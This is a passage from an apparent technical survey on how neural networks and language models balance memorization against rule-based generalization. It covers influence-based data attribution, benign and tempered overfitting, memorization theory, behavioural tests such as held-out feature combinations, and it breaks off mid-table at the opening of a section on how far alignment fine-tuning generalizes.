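In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the check to grammar, using small models trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Retraining without these influential sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern by a median of 12 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the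 test lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The influential sentences met some of the structural conditions that define the pattern 4.7 times as often as the random ones.

Facts are harder to trace. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that link two entities, such as Paris and France, and looked for those sentences among the most influential ones. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the top-ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, probably because the method rescales every gradient to the same length.

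Factual recall looks less tidy here than in Ruis and colleagues' account, although single sentences in small models are not comparable with 512-token documents in large ones. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, about two in five of those it had learned, when the linking sentences were removed along with many that mentioned only one of the entities. It also gained some facts, partly because deleting a capital removed a competing wrong answer. The facts it kept must have had other support, or the filters missed some of their sources.

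Grammar was easier, but the results varied by construction. Up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30 percent did for reflexives such as "himself", which a BM25 word search found perfectly.

#### Why known sources rank low

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that the standard calculation recovers a smaller share of a fact's sources when many documents state the fact in different words. They taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but 45 percent when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. TRAK, another popular method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

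The cause is partly the loss function. The cross-entropy gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the token stating it with p = 0.99, that token's gradient is scaled by 0.01, and the gradients from the rest of the document outweigh it. The perfectly fitted line had zero influences for the same reason. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in place of log p, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents mixed in, this raised the recovery rate of a plain gradient comparison from 1 to 100 percent.

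The correction also worked on an existing collection of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Factual accuracy fell by 46 percent when the ranking used both changes, compared with 30 percent without them.

### Matching text word for word

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens, using the same search method as the infini-gram model. Starting from each word of an answer, it finds the longest string that also occurs in the training text, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a short biography of Celine Dion breaks into several such pieces, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

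An exact match proves that the words were in the training data, which an influence score cannot do. But a match does not prove that the model would have answered differently without those words. Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program breaks long matches into short ones that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

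Word matching gave similar results for moral dilemmas and mathematics. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports little overlap with training text. Of the copied tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent were in the decision, but a decision is too short to contain many of the matches.

### Two readings of diffuse influence

When many procedural documents each contribute a little to an answer, the model may have abstracted the procedure from them, or the influence kernel may be too imprecise to identify the few documents that matter.

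Yu and colleagues' results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In one of their tasks, a model was trained on invented rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle belongs in, and then tested on new objects. Only the documents about a rule could have taught it, yet no standard gradient method recovered more than 32 percent of them. One of these documents ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under cross-entropy, and switching to log-odds with no other change moved it to 12th. The arithmetic results of Ruis and colleagues could be distorted in the same way, because the answer to 7 − 4 appears many times in training and a model predicts it with near certainty. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, but that cannot restore the contribution of one confidently predicted token in a long document.

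A blunt kernel does not explain everything, though. It should have linked the control questions to one another as readily as the real ones, since both sets looked alike. It also should not pick out sentences that matter for one grammatical pattern and hardly at all for others. When Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for a pattern, accuracy on that pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for a different pattern lowered it by only 0.3. Influence was spread over tens of thousands of sentences but was still specific to a pattern, as one would expect if the models had abstracted that pattern.

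The case for abstraction is stronger for grammar than for mathematics because Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences from the original training data and trained new models from scratch. Ruis and colleagues tested removal only on fine-tuning data, so they did not establish whether their models would still find slopes if pretraining had not included the documents that explain how.

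## How one network holds both rules and exceptions

A language model has to learn grammar, which thousands of sentences share, and also facts that appear in only a few documents. The English past tense requires both kinds of learning. Speakers need the "-ed" rule to form the past tense of a new verb, and they have to memorize exceptions such as "went" to avoid saying "goed". A network that handles both must divide its capacity between the rule and the exceptions, and storing the exceptions might make it worse at applying the rule.

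### Fitting wrong labels without ruining prediction

Deep networks often fit nearly all their training labels and still predict well. Statisticians long expected such models to predict badly, because a model that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. Researchers had already seen good prediction despite a near-perfect fit in boosting and random forests, which combine the votes of many classifiers. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) tested for it systematically in kernel machines. On six real datasets and two artificial ones, machines with no training error predicted well on new data, even when many training labels were wrong. Stopping training early improved the results only slightly, if at all.

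Nearest-neighbor methods show how this can happen. If 10 percent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, a one-nearest-neighbor predictor with plenty of data copies a wrong label for about 10 percent of new cases. Each wrong label causes errors only for the new cases closest to it.

*Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) studies a smoother that weights each stored example's label by 1/distance^β, where distance is measured from the input to that example. The weight is infinite at distance zero, so the smoother always reproduces its training labels. Its other predictions depend on how β compares with the number of input dimensions, d.

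In one dimension, suppose examples are one unit apart and a single label is wrong. With weights of 1/distance², the wrong label outweighs all the others within 0.44 units of its example, however many others there are. This is only slightly less than the 0.5 units for one nearest neighbor. With weights of 1/distance, distant examples count for more, so the wrong label outweighs the others only within 0.067 units if there are 1,000 correct examples on each side, or 0.035 units if there are a million.

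With weights of 1/√distance, distant examples count too much. If the middle tenth of a line belongs to one class and the rest to another, the examples outside the middle outweigh those inside it, and the smoother misclassifies nearly the whole middle even if every training label is correct.

The same pattern holds in any number of dimensions d. When β equals d, overfitting is benign, meaning that the harm from wrong labels vanishes as data accumulate. When β is larger, overfitting is tempered, meaning that the harm remains but is small if few labels are wrong. When β is smaller, overfitting can be catastrophic, with large errors no matter how few labels are wrong.

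*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) introduced the middle category, "tempered", because it describes deep networks best. Fitting wrong labels makes these networks less accurate but does not ruin them. The researchers trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles until it fit every label. More wrong labels led to more test errors, and extra data did not remove them. Stopping training early can avoid these added errors.

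The theory also predicts that, with unlimited data and no ridge penalty, the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic while the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/σ), is tempered. But Belkin, Ma and Mandal found that the two performed about equally well, so results for unlimited data can be a poor guide to practice. Mallinar and colleagues also calculate that the Laplace kernel's extra error shrinks as 1/d. This may be why *Fit without fear* (2021) reports that the Laplace kernel stayed very close to the lowest possible error with 80 percent of the data corrupted.

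Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, prove that overfitting can be benign: a weighted nearest-neighbor method can fit every noisy label and still approach the lowest possible error. However, the method still gives wrong answers in a small region around each mislabeled example. With enough data, these regions take up almost no space, yet every input has one nearby. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra suggest that these regions could explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to make a network fail.

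### Why rare cases call for memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorizing some labels is necessary for accurate prediction. The argument uses a precise definition of memorization. For training example i, compare the probability that the model gives the example's label after training on the full dataset S with the probability after training without the example:

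mem(i) = P(correct on xᵢ, trained on S) − P(correct on xᵢ, trained on S without i)

A label counts as memorized if the difference is large, for instance above 0.5. The model then gets the example right only because the example was in its training data.

Each class in a real dataset mixes many kinds of case, such as birds of different species seen from different angles, and most kinds are rare. A dataset of n examples therefore contains many kinds only once. Some of these single examples are flukes that will hardly ever recur. Others belong to kinds that each make up about 1/n of all cases, and there are enough of these kinds to affect accuracy. A learner cannot distinguish the useful examples from the flukes after seeing each only once, so it has to memorize both.

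Feldman calculates how much a learner's error increases when it does not fit examples that are the only one of their kind. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15 percent.

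The same reasoning applies to labels that may be wrong. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is usually still the best guess for that kind, so the learner should memorize it. If many similar examples have a different label, they show that this one is wrong, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm.

A memorized label improves predictions only if the learner extends it to similar cases. Feldman expects nearest-neighbor methods to do this and proves that some linear classifiers do. This kind of memorization is example-based generalization on a small scale. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

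The argument holds only if a rare case's label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. This is true of the past tense of "go", but not of the sum of two large numbers, which a learner that has learned the rule for addition can work out without having seen it.

Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. These drops fit the theory, but private training also adds randomness, which can lower accuracy by itself.

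### The Rules-and-Facts model

Feldman's theory scores a learner only on new cases. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, also score it on the exceptions it has seen. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden list of weights w defines the rule, which gives the label +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. A training label follows the rule with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it is a "fact", +1 or −1 at random. The learner does not know which labels are facts. It faces two tests:

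- **Generalization error** is the share of new inputs on which its answer differs from the rule.
- **Memorization error** is the share of the training facts that it gets wrong.

During training, the facts look exactly like label noise, but ignoring them, unlike ignoring noise, lowers the learner's score. A linear model cannot do well on both the rule and the facts, because a model that learned the rule perfectly would get half of the facts wrong.

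A kernel machine can do better, and only two properties of its kernel matter. Farné and colleagues consider kernels that depend on ρ = x·x′/d, which is close to 0 for two different inputs and close to 1 for an input compared with itself. Over the narrow range near 0, the kernel is almost a straight line, so it is enough to know

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The linear part, μ₁², lets the machine learn the rule by combining information across examples. The rest, μ⋆², is extra similarity that an input has only with itself. It lets the machine store one example's label while barely changing its predictions for other inputs.

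In kernel ridge regression, the table of kernel values between training examples is roughly μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I, apart from a constant, where the rows of X are the training inputs. The ridge penalty adds λI to this table. On new inputs, μ⋆² and λ therefore have the same effect, and only their sum matters. On the facts, their effects are opposite. A larger λ lets the machine miss training labels, while a larger μ⋆² gives each label more storage of its own. The error on the rule is lowest when

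λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, the machine needs no penalty. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as kernel ridge regression can. If μ⋆² is smaller, the machine fails to recall some facts when it uses the penalty that is best for learning the rule. If μ⋆² is larger, the machine still recalls the facts but learns the rule less well, because λ can't be negative.

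In one of the paper's cases, ε = 0.1 and there are two rule-following examples per input dimension. The right-hand side is then 0.94μ₁². With the best penalty, all four models below have a generalization error of 20.8 percent, close to the 20.1 percent of the best possible method. The other figures follow from the paper's equations.

| Model | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Facts wrong, best penalty | Rule error, almost no penalty | Facts wrong, almost no penalty |
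|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Kernel from S-shaped units | 0.09 | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Kernel from threshold units (ReLU) | 0.36 | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Kernel matched to the task | 0.94 | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

The errors on the rule are high because two examples per dimension is very little data. Kernel ridge regression also improves slowly with more data. It needs about 100 times as many examples to cut its error to a tenth, compared with 10 times for the best possible method. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

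They also tested learned features on photographs. The training set had 4,916 correctly labeled cats and dogs and 1,228 cars with random labels. After training each network, they froze its representation and refitted only the output layer, using a range of penalties. With untrained random features, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels. With features from a trained four-layer network, the best output layer reproduced every car's label.

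Feature learning can therefore ease the conflict between rules and exceptions, though this test is easier than the mathematical model. A network can treat cars separately because they look unlike cats and dogs, but irregular verbs have no such visible difference from regular ones. The test also covers only the labels of the exact training images, whereas in Feldman's theory a memorized example is useful because it helps with similar cases.

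### Comparing layers with nearest neighbors

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, looked for memorization inside image networks. At each layer, they classified images by a vote among the 30 training images with the closest activations. In the deepest network, the vote at the layer before the output matched the network's predictions on almost 100 percent of new images. They conclude that the network learns a new measure of distance and then predicts by nearest neighbors.

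That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Linear classifiers fitted to the same layer also agreed with the network very often. Once training has gathered each class into its own cluster, almost any method will give the same answers, so agreement does not show that the network looks up examples. Behavioral tests are needed to tell whether it does.

Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to learn except each image's label. Classifiers fitted to the early layers could not reproduce these labels, but those fitted to the last layers could. Once a network had memorized its training set, it agreed with the nearest neighbors almost perfectly on training images but less than before on new ones.

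### Recovering true labels from a corrupted network

Most real datasets contain mostly correct labels and some wrong ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied this mixture by giving a share of the training images random labels. When 80 percent of the images in a ten-class dataset get random labels, about 72 percent of the labels change, because a random label sometimes matches the original.

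They then built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of one layer. For each class, the probe finds the directions along which the activations of that class's training images vary. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's activations. They trained the probe on the same corrupted labels as the network.

| Network and dataset, 72% of labels changed | Network's accuracy | Probe's accuracy at a good layer |
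|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 34% | over 80% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25% | about 75% |

The best probe beat the network in 31 of 32 cases, which covered eight combinations of network and dataset at four levels of corruption. The exception was a ResNet at the lowest level of corruption. Other simple probes, including nearest neighbors, did about as well.

Ketha and Ramaswamy consider the reasons largely unclear, but simple averaging probably contributes. Among the training images labeled "3" in the MNIST row, about 28 percent are 3s, while each other digit makes up about 8 percent. A probe that summarizes the whole class can pick up this largest group, whereas the network's output has to match every wrong label. Training must also have improved the representation, even with mostly wrong labels, because probes on later layers often did better than the same probe on the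 raw images.

In another test, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on entirely random labels and gave the true labels only to the probe, which reached 95 percent accuracy on MNIST. This is weaker evidence that the network had learned the rule, because the probe got the rule from its own labels. But it does show that memorizing random labels had not erased the differences between digits.

In these networks, the same layers can hold both rules and exceptions. In many of the networks trained on partly corrupted labels, a single probe on a late layer reproduced nearly all the corrupted training labels and also classified new images better than the network did. The late layers, where Cohen and colleagues found memorization, can therefore also hold much of what the network needs to apply the rule.

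## Experiments that tell example-based from rule-based generalization

Behavioral tests measure only how a network answers cases where example-based and rule-based generalization should give different results, without using its internal activations.

### Holding out a combination

Dasgupta and colleagues use colored shapes that fit into a four-cell table. The learner never sees the green circle in training and has to label it afterward.

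| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | dax | held out |
| **Purple** | fep | fep |

The color rule gives "dax". Overall resemblance gives a near tie, so a single answer is weak evidence of which one a learner used. The test therefore compares learners trained on different cells.

Suppose a learner multiplies an example's similarity by 0.2 for each feature that differs from the query, and picks labels in proportion to their total similarity. When the query is the green circle, the green diamond and the purple circle each have a similarity of 0.2, and the purple diamond has 0.04. With one example per cell, the learner's chance of answering "dax" depends on the training set as follows.

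| Condition | Cells seen in training | By resemblance | By the simplest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond, purple circle | 50% | Depends on the preferred feature |
| Zero shot | Green diamond, purple diamond | 83% | 100% |
| Partial exposure | All three | 45% | 100% |

Adding the purple circle to the zero-shot set makes no difference to a learner with the color rule, which already labels it correctly. For a learner that relies on resemblance, the purple circle is a fep with the same shape as the green circle. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore score a learner by subtracting its accuracy after partial exposure from its zero-shot accuracy. A score of zero indicates a rule, and a large score indicates reliance on resemblance. The cue-conflict condition instead measures which feature the learner prefers when both predict the label equally well.

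In a check of the score on points in a plane, logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored about zero. A Gaussian kernel method scored high, and higher still with a narrower kernel. Small neural networks scored between logistic regression and the kernel method.

In one of these checks, Dasgupta and colleagues gave logistic regression the product of the two features as an extra input. Its score rose well above zero, even though logistic regression stores no examples. A penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero brought the score back down. The score therefore reflects how many features a decision depends on, not whether the learner stores examples. A learner that adopted the rule "a dax is green and a diamond" would also look example-based.

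Larger tests on real data gave high scores. A small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It labeled 84 percent of the held-out reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition but only 30 percent after partial exposure, where resemblance alone would give about 50 percent. The network also learned to detect "film" more easily than sentiment, and it labeled only 20 percent of reviews correctly in the cue-conflict condition.

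Dasgupta and colleagues trained an image network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, using a training set with no blond men. The network classified about 60 percent of blond men correctly. When they also removed all the blond women from the training set, accuracy on blond men rose to 75 percent. The blond women had been consistent with the correct rule, but they had led the network to associate blond hair with women.

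Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label, which any learner might pick up. Dasgupta and colleagues reject this simpler explanation because networks did much better on other training sets with the same correlation. However, any such set has to include some examples of the held-out combination, which makes the test easier. Their control shows that the correlation alone does not determine the outcome, but it doesn't separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of never seeing the held-out combination.

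### Information in weights and information in context

A transformer can get its examples from training or from the prompt. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of example. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, half for each of two features, and the model read twelve labeled items before an unlabeled one.

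In the test of the weights, each item's label stayed the same throughout training, and the twelve context items gave no information about it. The model followed the rule completely on the held-out combination in all ten training runs.

To test generalization from context, they first trained the model on sequences with new random labels each time, so it had to get the answer from the context. The model could solve those sequences either by copying the label of a matching item or by inferring a rule. Given the three cells in its context, the model was equally likely to choose the label of either item that shared a feature with the query. Attention could produce this tie directly, since it blends the values of tokens in proportion to their similarity to the query.

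Training could change the model's preference for examples in context. When Chan and colleagues trained the model on partial-exposure sequences in which the rule always gave the correct answer, it also followed the rule on new sequences. Making the model larger without changing the data did not have this effect.

They then gave the test to a language model with 70 billion parameters, using descriptions such as "a red triangle" and nonsense labels. Because the model might already prefer color or shape, they compared its answers with those it gave to a control prompt that left out the third kind of item. The model favored color in the control. When the third kind of item made either color or shape predictive, the model used that feature more often than in the control, so its generalization from context was partly rule-based. Generalization was less rule-based in a model with 7 billion parameters,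 and almost entirely based on resemblance in one with a billion.

Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many sparse rules and that only larger models learn to look for them in a prompt. The experiment on training data makes this plausible but does not confirm it for language. They also did not test what language models do with information in their weights, because that would require controlling the training text and retraining the models.

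The contrast between weights and context does not always hold either. The networks in the film-review and celebrity tests also stored what they learned from training in their weights, yet they tended to generalize by resemblance to training examples. The two studies differ in architecture, data and how hard the features are to learn, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

The result can also depend on the length of training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences from a limited number of random processes and compared their predictions with four reference predictors. Two of these identify which training process produced the context and use its known probabilities. The other two estimate the probabilities from the context alone, so they also work for new processes. With an intermediate number of training processes,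 the network first behaved like a predictor that works for new processes, then moved toward one that works only for the training processes. A test at a single point in training could support either the example-based or the rule-based account, depending on when it was run.

Limited storage is one possible reason why learning in weights favors rules. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), the most information fine-tuning can store is the number of trainable weights times the bits per weight, and full fine-tuning shares that space with everything from pretraining. A context memory starts fresh with each prompt and can keep everything that fits in its window. The limit on weights might favor compact rules when a model learns from a huge body of text, but it can't explain the experiment with 64-number items, whose few labels would have fitted easily into the weights.

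### Invented adjectives

English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness", as in "availability" and "selfishness". The choice of suffix is regular for some adjectives and varies for others. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, later published in PNAS, used this variation to compare rule-based and example-based explanations of a language model's choices. They studied GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public.

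They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns built from them occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they recorded which noun GPT-J found more probable, using 12 different prompts. They then fitted two older models from cognitive science to the real words in the Pile:

- The Minimal Generalization Learner compares pairs of words, extracts rules such as "after -tive, add -ity", and applies the most reliable rule that fits.
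- The Generalized Context Model stores every word and picks the ending whose stored words have the highest total similarity to the new one. This is a kernel method applied to spelling.

One version of each model counted every distinct word once (by type), and the other counted every occurrence in the text (by token). The table gives the percentage of choices on which each version agreed with GPT-J.

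| Adjective ending | Rules, by type | Rules, by token | Examples, by type | Examples, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able (regular) | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish (regular) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive (variable) | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous (variable) | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular endings can't distinguish between the explanations, because every version makes the same predictions about them. This also limits what earlier studies of regular grammar could establish about rules in language models.

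The invented word "pepulative" shows how the explanations differ on variable endings. Both rule versions predict "-ity", because "-tive" usually takes it. Of the nouns formed from real words in "-lative", 88 end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", so the example model that counts each distinct word once also predicts "-ity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" 26 times, so the example model that counts every occurrence favors "-ness", as GPT-J did.

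Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute a rule-based account of these choices, but the fits alone don't support so strong a conclusion. For "-ive", the best example model's lead over the better rule model was not statistically significant. For "-ous", the lead was significant, but the example model's predictions still differed from GPT-J's choices in about three cases out of ten. When each word was counted only once, the example model did worse than the rule model on both variable endings.

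Their second argument uses real words. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, they reason, it should be equally confident about common and rare ones. They compared nouns that occur more than 100 times in the Pile with those that occur at most ten times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns for all ten endings they tested, including the most regular. This is good evidence that GPT-J's weights store many individual nouns. It doesn't exclude a rule, since one network can store both a rule and individual examples. Familiarity with a noun would then add to the confidence that the rule supplies.

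#### Comparison with people

Twenty-two native English speakers also chose between the two nouns for every invented adjective. The table gives the percentage of adjectives for which each model's choice matched that of most speakers.

| Adjective ending | Rules, by type | Examples, by type | Examples, by token | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
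| -ive | 72 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44.0 |
| -ous | 56 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40.0 |

An example-based model also described the human choices best, so example-based generalization does not by itself make a language model unlike people. GPT-J differs from people in giving frequent words more influence, whereas people seem to count each distinct word as one example. Counting distinct words is a small abstraction, because it ignores how often each word occurred.

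GPT-4 matched the speakers even less closely than the much smaller GPT-J on the variable endings, and its agreement with them was below the 50 percent expected by chance. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The speakers all had college degrees, and their vocabulary may differ from that of the web pages and forum posts in the Pile.

### When memorizers look abstract

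Other researchers look at the order in which a model learns things. A model that distinguishes classes of verbs before individual verbs might seem to start from abstractions. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model with copies saved throughout its training.

Researchers compared verbs that take a recipient, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". At each stage of training, they recorded a language model's probabilities for the word after phrases like "gave … to the" and measured how far these differed between verbs. The probabilities began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within a class. In a second pair of classes, both differences began at the same time.

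Jian and Manning also built a simple memorizer that counted the words near each verb. In the memorizer, differences between individual verbs appeared before verb classes did, the opposite of the order in GPT-2. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias toward forming abstractions.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, a paper from August 2026, undercut both the conclusion and the control. They simulated memorizers that learn about each verb only from its own occurrences, share nothing between verbs and have no representation of classes. One of them estimates the probability of word t after a verb as

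P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of words observed after that verb, V is the vocabulary size (1,000 here) and k sets how cautious the learner is. Before any data arrive, every word has a probability of 0.001. With k = 0.001, a single observation raises the observed word to about 0.5. With k = 1, it raises the word only to about 0.002.

| k | Classes separate first | Individual verbs differ first | Tie or no result |
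|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 19.1% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 12.7% |

The same memorizer can therefore appear to learn either examples or abstractions first, depending on its caution. A second memorizer, which moves smoothly toward each verb's true probabilities without sampling noise, appeared to learn abstractions first in 85 percent of runs.

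This happens because the criteria for "learned" differ between classes and individual verbs. A learner passes the class test if a verb is closer to its own class than to the other, however small the distances are. It passes the individual-verb test only if the average distance within a class exceeds a fixed threshold. A cautious learner's probabilities all stay close together at first, so it can pass the class test long before the individual-verb test.

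Jian and Manning's memorizer used only k = 0.5, so its failure to match GPT-2 doesn't rule out other memorizers. The values of k from the simulations don't carry over directly, because the simulations used invented word frequencies and a small vocabulary. Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that the order of learning can't rule out that GPT-2 is a memorizer, not that it is one. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives an independent reason to expect models to learn shared patterns early. A pattern that many examples share gets frequent, consistent gradient updates, while a detail of one example gets few.

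Houghton and Kapatsinski also raise the deeper objection that a network storing everything in shared weights may not cleanly separate knowledge of items from knowledge of classes. Part of what makes the probabilities after "give" distinctive is what "give" has in common with "sell", so learning about the verb already involves learning about its class.

Testing with new cases avoids the timing problem but not the deeper objection. The simulated memorizers cannot make predictions about a verb they have never seen, and after one occurrence they can predict only the word that followed it. A learner with verb classes could use that occurrence to assign the new verb to a class and predict other suitable words.

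*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses held-out cases in this way, with an artificial grammar whose true probabilities are known. Using those probabilities improves on a naive model's score by 14.51 bits, which is the most that learning the grammar can achieve. The model is learning the grammar if its scores on familiar and held-out sequences improve together toward that limit. If its scores on familiar sequences improve beyond the limit, it must have memorized which combinations occurred in training.

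### What new proofs can and cannot show

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that in problems with many constraints to satisfy at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The following month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson shared the news in a post ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a dismissive name for language models.

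These proofs rule out one version of the memory account, in which a model finds a stored answer and returns it, because nobody had published a proof of either statement. The closest human result on unique games was a September 14 preprint by the mathematician Dor Minzer and two doctoral students. According to *Seven Years' Work at Risk of Being Scooped by AI*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), the preprint proved the weaker 4-to-1 version of the conjecture, so even a model with access to it could not have copied the full result.

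A model could still build a new proof from familiar steps. Image generators can combine patches from different training images into a picture that resembles none of them, and a language model can similarly combine known lemmas and techniques. The analogy is imperfect, because an image can look plausible even if its patches give a pair of trousers three legs, whereas a proof with one bad step fails. Something in the system has to keep the whole argument consistent. That could be the model's grasp of the argument or a long search that discards failed attempts, and we can't tell which from the finished proof.

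Whether the steps are familiar depends on the level of description. Every Lean proof, like every formal version of a human proof, applies a fixed set of logical rules, so at that level all mathematics is recombination. Looking at constructions and methods is more informative. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the conjecture for years, as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is a way of representing information, and she noted that it differs from two standard codes, the long code and the short code.

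Her judgment is the best evidence here that the model went beyond known components, but it was a first impression, texted on the night of the release. She complained that the paper relied heavily on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the new proofs. The code might turn out to combine older ideas in an unfamiliar form.

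Another result in the release bears on a cruder kind of blending, in which a system averages the opinions in its training text. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a certain kind of stored information is enough to carry out any quantum operation efficiently. OpenAI's model proved that it is. Aaronson says most experts expected the opposite, so a system that averaged opinions this way would have guessed wrong.

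None of these proofs has the control that makes the green circle informative. Outsiders don't know which arguments the training data contained, and there is no second model that differs only in never having seen a particular technique. Researchers could make that comparison by removing every text that uses a known method from the training data, training a new model, and giving it problems that need the method. If the model reinvented the method, it could not have done so by recombining stored uses of it.

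## How far behavior taught by examples extends in alignment training

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Much of it consists of fine-tuning the model on example prompts paired with good responses. Users then put the model in situations that no example covers. How well it behaves there depends on whether it has learned a principle, such as honesty, or only how to respond to prompts similar to the examples.

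### What one training step predicts

Let m(x) be the model's preference for good conduct in situation x, measured as the log-probability of a good response minus that of a bad one. One small gradient step on an example with prompt z and good response y changes this preference by about

Δm(x) ≈ η ∇m(x) · ∇log p(y | z)

The dot product is a tangent kernel between the new situation and the example. In *COLD-Steer*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) derive the corresponding equation for a model's internal activations.

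To see what each answer predicts, suppose every gradient has two parts. The shared part has length 1 and is the same for all cases the principle covers. The specific part has length 3 and is at right angles to the shared part and to the specific parts of unlike cases. The table gives the effect of one step on the average of the training examples, leaving out η.

| Training examples | Effect on a training example | Effect on an unlike case |
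|---|---|---|
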